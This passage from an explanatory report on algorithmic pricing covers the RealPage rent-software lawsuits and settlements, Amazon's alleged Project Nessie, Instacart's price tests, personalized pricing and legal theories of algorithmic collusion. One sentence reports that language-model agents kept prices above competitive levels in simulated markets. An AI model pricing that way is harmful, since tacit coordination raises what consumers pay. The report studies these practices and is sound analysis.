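| American apartments, 2019 | Joint against separate profit maximization, in a demand model | $25 a month higher | About $1.25 billion a year in higher rents | Depends on the model of demand and costs |
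| Online medicines | Retailers with unequal repricing speeds | Higher for all sellers | Consumers pay more | Depends on a model of how sellers compete |
| Amazon | Repricing patterns over time | Resets push prices back up | Depends on when people shop | Patterns fit collusion but don't prove it |
| One American airline | Actual pricing practice against what full optimization requires | Ignoring substitution lowers fares, high forecasts raise them | Mixed | A single company |
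| One grocery chain | Prices after electronic labels arrived | Virtually no surges | No harm from surges | Average price level not covered |

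## Investigations, company documents and lawsuits

Price records rarely show how a program set a price, so researchers who study petrol stations and apartments have to infer it. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and such cases have produced detailed public accounts of pricing software at RealPage and Amazon. But these accounts come mostly from the plaintiffs, and none of the cases described here has gone to trial.

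### How RealPage's software set rents, according to the government

In August 2024 the American government and several states sued RealPage, the largest provider of rent-setting software in the United States. In January 2025 they added six property managers to the case. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the eventual settlement to the public, lists three allegations:

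- Landlords unlawfully shared confidential data with each other through RealPage.
- They agreed to use software that they knew would align their rents.
- RealPage used its store of confidential data to monopolize the market for such software.

The software drew rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings. One product, AI Revenue Management, contains three trained models. The first predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves the new rent and one after. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the building, and recommends a rent.

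Some buildings had less than two years of leasing records, or too few apartments of one type, for RealPage to estimate demand. For these it used either another building's records, known as surrogate data, or a synthetic demand curve drawn without leasing data. Suppose two new buildings on the same street, with different owners, are both given a straight demand line that reaches zero at a rent of $3,000, and both have a cost of $1,000 per apartment. The profit-maximizing formula gives a rent of $2,000 at both. If RealPage revises the line, both rents move by the same amount, so each building's records show how tenants respond when both rents change together. Sellers who ignore each other end up at the monopoly price when their prices move together in this way.

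The government also objected to rules that overrode the models. The software had a price floor and a price ceiling, both based on competitors' data. It never recommended a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling, so the rules limited errors that favoured tenants but not errors that favoured landlords. For example, if the floor is $1,400, the ceiling is $1,600, and the models arrive at $1,300, $1,500 and $1,700 equally often, their average is $1,500. The floor raises $1,300 to $1,400, but the ceiling doesn't lower $1,700, so the average recommendation rises to $1,533.

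The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes an arrangement between RealPage and Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. Willow Bridge sent RealPage confidential leasing data and reviewed its software's recommendations every day. RealPage used the data to advise Willow Bridge's competitors, and used their data to advise Willow Bridge.

### What the settlement changed

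RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The table gives its main terms.

| Subject | Rule for RealPage |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | Use only the owner's own private data and public data, with two exceptions |
| Training the models | Use only private data that are at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
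| Local detail in models trained on private data | Nothing finer than a state, and nothing finer than the whole country in new models |
| Floors and ceilings | Allow equal room above and below, within limits that each landlord sets |
| Meetings with landlords | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends drawn from private data |

The first exception lets RealPage use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area when a building is new. The second lets it keep using competitor surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

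The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission by RealPage, and the two sides agreed to it without a trial. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that RealPage's lawyer denied wrongdoing. The government said it settled to avoid the time, cost and uncertainty of a trial. The settlement is fairly good evidence of how the software worked, since rules about price floors and surrogate data would be pointless if RealPage had never used them, but it gives no evidence of how much those features raised rents.

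Critics argue that landlords can also fix prices with public data. *'Terrible for Renters'*, in Common Dreams, quotes one who said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Evidence from Germany, where every petrol station's prices are public, partly supports the critics, because margins still rose where neighbouring stations all adopted pricing software. But hiding competitors' public rents from the software would not be a safe remedy, because a demand model without rivals' prices can underestimate how many tenants a rent increase would drive away.

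### Who is still suing, and what renters get

The federal settlement sets rules of conduct but does not compensate renters, who had been filing their own lawsuits since late 2022. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the renters' settlements, describes a fund of $359,925,000 from about 40 landlords and managers. The landlords and managers deny all wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. RealPage is not listed among the companies that settled. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, and they have until 29 January 2027 to file a claim. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlements on 15 October 2026.

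The settlement fund equals about three and a half months of the $105 million a month in extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate renters would pay if landlords coordinated. This comparison cannot show whether the estimate is too high or the settlement too low, because the amount defendants will pay to avoid a trial depends on the strength of the evidence and legal costs as well as the harm.

Several states are still pursuing their own claims. Two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each settled with nine states for $7 million, according to Courthouse News for Greystar and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) for LivCor. RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over. The states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the renters' litigation,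 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four other states and Washington, D.C., may seek fines and injunctions but not compensation for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

### Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023. Most of the case concerns how Amazon treats sellers on its marketplace, but one claim is about a pricing tool called Project Nessie, which the FTC's *Complaint* (2023) describes in detail.

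In the early 2010s Amazon tested whether other online shops' pricing programs followed its prices, and found that they often matched its increases. It then built Nessie, a tool that predicted how likely the shop with the lowest price for a product was to follow an increase. When that was likely, Nessie raised Amazon's price, and Amazon kept the higher price if the other shop followed. The FTC alleges that Amazon began using Nessie in 2014 on products it sold itself, and paused it in 2019.

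Other shops often took a while to follow, and in the meantime Amazon was more expensive than at least one of them. Amazon allegedly accepted this risk if the others followed at least 20% of the time. Even a rate that low can be profitable. For example, two shops might each charge 8 for a product with a unit cost of 4 and earn a daily profit of 120. If the first raises its price to 10, it earns 150 a day when the second follows and 90 when it does not. If the first shop tries this on five such products, and the rival takes a day to react and follows on only one, the first shop loses 30 on each product on the first day, 150 in all. It then withdraws the four increases that failed. The one that worked earns an extra 30 a day, so the shop recovers its loss after five more days and keeps earning the extra 30 a day after that.

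According to the FTC, the results were large:

- In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for almost $194 million.
- Amazon estimated that the tool added $334 million to its profit in 2018, including nearly $57 million from books.
- By Amazon's calculations, Nessie added more than $1 billion in profit from 2016 through 2018.

The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during the holiday season and on Prime Day, its annual sale, because customers and the media were paying more attention. In January 2017 it ran the tool on twice as many products as before the holidays to make up for lost profit. In January 2022 the head of Amazon's stores asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again.

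The FTC treats the extra profit as money that Amazon's customers would otherwise have kept. If Amazon's estimates are right, this understates their loss. In the example, the first shop's profit rises by 30 when both shops charge 10, but its 25 remaining customers each pay 2 more, or 50 in total. The other 20 makes up for the profit lost on customers who stopped buying. The FTC's figure also leaves out the extra that people paid at shops that followed Amazon's price increases.

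An Amazon spokesman gave Fortune (2023) a different explanation, saying that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said Amazon ran it for a few years on a subset of products, but it did not work as intended and the company scrapped it. The FTC's figures are hard to reconcile with a tool that failed, and the agency says Amazon was already making a profit on the products concerned. But higher profit alone cannot show why Amazon built Nessie, because a tool that undid a price war would also raise profit. Either way, shoppers paid more than they would have if the lower prices had lasted, though how long they would have lasted is unknown.

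In September 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the Nessie claim. Schwartz (2026) calls the ruling an important victory for the FTC in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the tool in March 2025, according to Law360. The FTC's case is due to go to trial in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*.

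### Instacart's price tests

In 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, working with Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, found that Instacart showed shoppers different prices for identical products at the same shops. Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that Instacart then ended what it described as tests. The company said it had assigned shoppers to groups at random and had not used their personal information to set prices.

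A shop can learn demand by showing different prices to randomly chosen shoppers. Suppose an app shows eggs at $4.00 to 40,000 shoppers and at $4.40 to another 40,000, and 4,000 people buy in the first group and 3,600 in the second. The 400-sale difference measures the effect of the extra 40 cents. On a straight line fitted to these results, the share of shoppers who buy falls by 2.5 percentage points per dollar and reaches zero at $8. If the eggs cost the shop $3, the most profitable price on that line is (8 + 3)/2 = $5.50.

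Shoppers who saw $4.40 paid a little more during the test, but a shop that relied on the estimated demand line would then raise everyone's price by $1.50, to $5.50. The line might be wrong at that price, which is far above both test prices.

Shoppers who compare screens can show that prices differ, but assigning prices by random group or by personal data can produce the same spread. To tell which method was used, an investigator would need to know whether the people who saw higher prices had something in common, such as income or shopping history. The finding is therefore consistent with Instacart's explanation but does not prove it. The explanation also covers only how the company assigned prices during the tests. A seller can then use the results to set one new price for everyone or, as ZipRecruiter did in 2015, to work out a different price for each customer.

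### Personal data in prices

In January 2025, FTC staff reported that companies selling personalized pricing tools worked with at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing retailers. The figure does not show how many of these clients charged individual customers different prices, and Durbin and D'Innocenzio write that nobody knows how common the practice is.

In 2026 the FTC proposed an enforcement policy warning businesses that they may break consumer protection law if they use personal data to set individual prices without disclosing it. Customers who know that a price is personal can compare it with a friend's or look elsewhere. The policy would not limit how high the price can be. Economic theory gives no general answer on whether personalized pricing leaves buyers worse off.

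The clearest official action against a retailer was a 2022 lawsuit by California prosecutors against Target, a large American chain. They alleged that its app raised the prices it displayed once shoppers entered a store. Shoppers who have already made the trip are less likely to leave over a small price difference, so a seller who knows where they are can charge more.

Target agreed to pay $5 million and to stop using geofencing to raise prices. Geofencing detects when a phone enters a certain area. Target said its app was meant to give accurate prices, which can differ between its stores and its website, and that it did not personalize prices based on a customer's data or behavior. The settlement does not establish whether Target meant to charge people more once they arrived at a store or only switched the app from online to store prices.

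### Why software that misreads demand breaks no cartel law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applies to agreements. The government could use it against RealPage because each landlord had signed a contract to share data and use the software. The law is much harder to use when sellers reach high prices separately. Schwartz classifies the possibilities using four scenarios that the law professors Ezrachi and Stucke proposed in 2015.

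- In the Messenger scenario, sellers agree on a price and use software to carry out the agreement. This is an ordinary cartel.
- In Hub and Spoke, competing sellers rely on the same pricing program. The allegations against RealPage come closest to this.
- In the Predictable Agent, each seller separately adopts a program that reacts to rivals in a predictable way, knowing that this will make high prices easier to sustain. Without an agreement, that is lawful under the Sherman Act.
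- In the Digital Eye, programs work out for themselves that coordination pays. Schwartz finds it hard to imagine that any existing competition law would prohibit this.

Schwartz thinks pricing programs do not yet seem capable of the last scenario. That may already be too confident, since language-model agents have kept prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, although it is unclear why.

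Nessie fits none of the four neatly, because Amazon allegedly exploited other shops' programs without their owners' cooperation. The FTC therefore relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. But that claim still depends on a firm having set out to manipulate its rivals. Two landlords who overcharge because each fits a demand line that leaves out the other's rent have not agreed on anything or manipulated anyone.

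Schwartz adds a fifth scenario, the Gullible Agent, for simple programs that copy a competitor's price without considering anything else. These programs are common because an online retailer can set one up with a few clicks by choosing a competitor, a position relative to its price, a floor and a ceiling. In 2011, a bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and a book about flies was eventually priced at $24 million. That price harmed nobody because nobody would pay it, but a program that copies a rival's moderately high price does more damage because customers still buy.

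Schwartz proposes a duty of care under which anyone who uses a pricing program would have to make sure that it is not unreasonably gullible. Users who fail to do so could be held responsible without proof of an agreement or of any intent to raise prices. Schwartz treats gullibility as a form of hackability, so the duty resembles the expectation that a company take reasonable steps against intruders. He prefers this duty to a broader competition law, which he thinks would also threaten useful business practices.

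There are good reasons to hesitate before imposing this duty. Price-matching programs copy a rival's cuts as well as its increases, so a small shop that stopped matching prices for fear of a lawsuit might keep its price high when a larger competitor lowered its own. Courts would also have to decide which programs are unreasonable, and proving harm would still require an estimate of the competitive price. The duty would burden millions of small sellers who know little about how their software works, although regulators could reduce that burden by placing the duty on software vendors instead.

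The proposal also misses sellers who make the opposite mistake and use software that leaves rivals out of its demand model. This software doesn't copy anyone, so it is not gullible in Schwartz's sense, but it can also raise prices. A duty that covered it would have to require something else, such as regular price tests independent of competitors' tests. In the models of Wu and Zeevi, constant independent testing brings prices back to the competitive level, but customers would face prices that keep changing at random.

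### The new rules

Legislators in at least 30 American states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to Durbin and D'Innocenzio, and the new state laws they describe deal with personal data. Maryland and New Jersey restricted its use in grocery pricing, with exceptions for certain loyalty discounts and promotions, and Connecticut did the same for a broader range of retail purchases. These laws could cover a supermarket that charges a shopper more because of her browsing history, but not random price tests, a tool like Nessie, or a seller that overcharges everyone because it has underestimated price sensitivity. The FTC's policy is still a proposal and would cover only personalized prices that a business fails to disclose. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage addresses competition between sellers by banning the use of current private data from competitors and one-sided price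 floors. The settlement that Willow Bridge signed in July 2026 also stops that company from pooling data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. Both settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and neither would prevent the overcharging that results when landlords use separate programs that do not account for one another. None of these rules covers Q-learning programs or language-model agents that arrive at high prices using public data.
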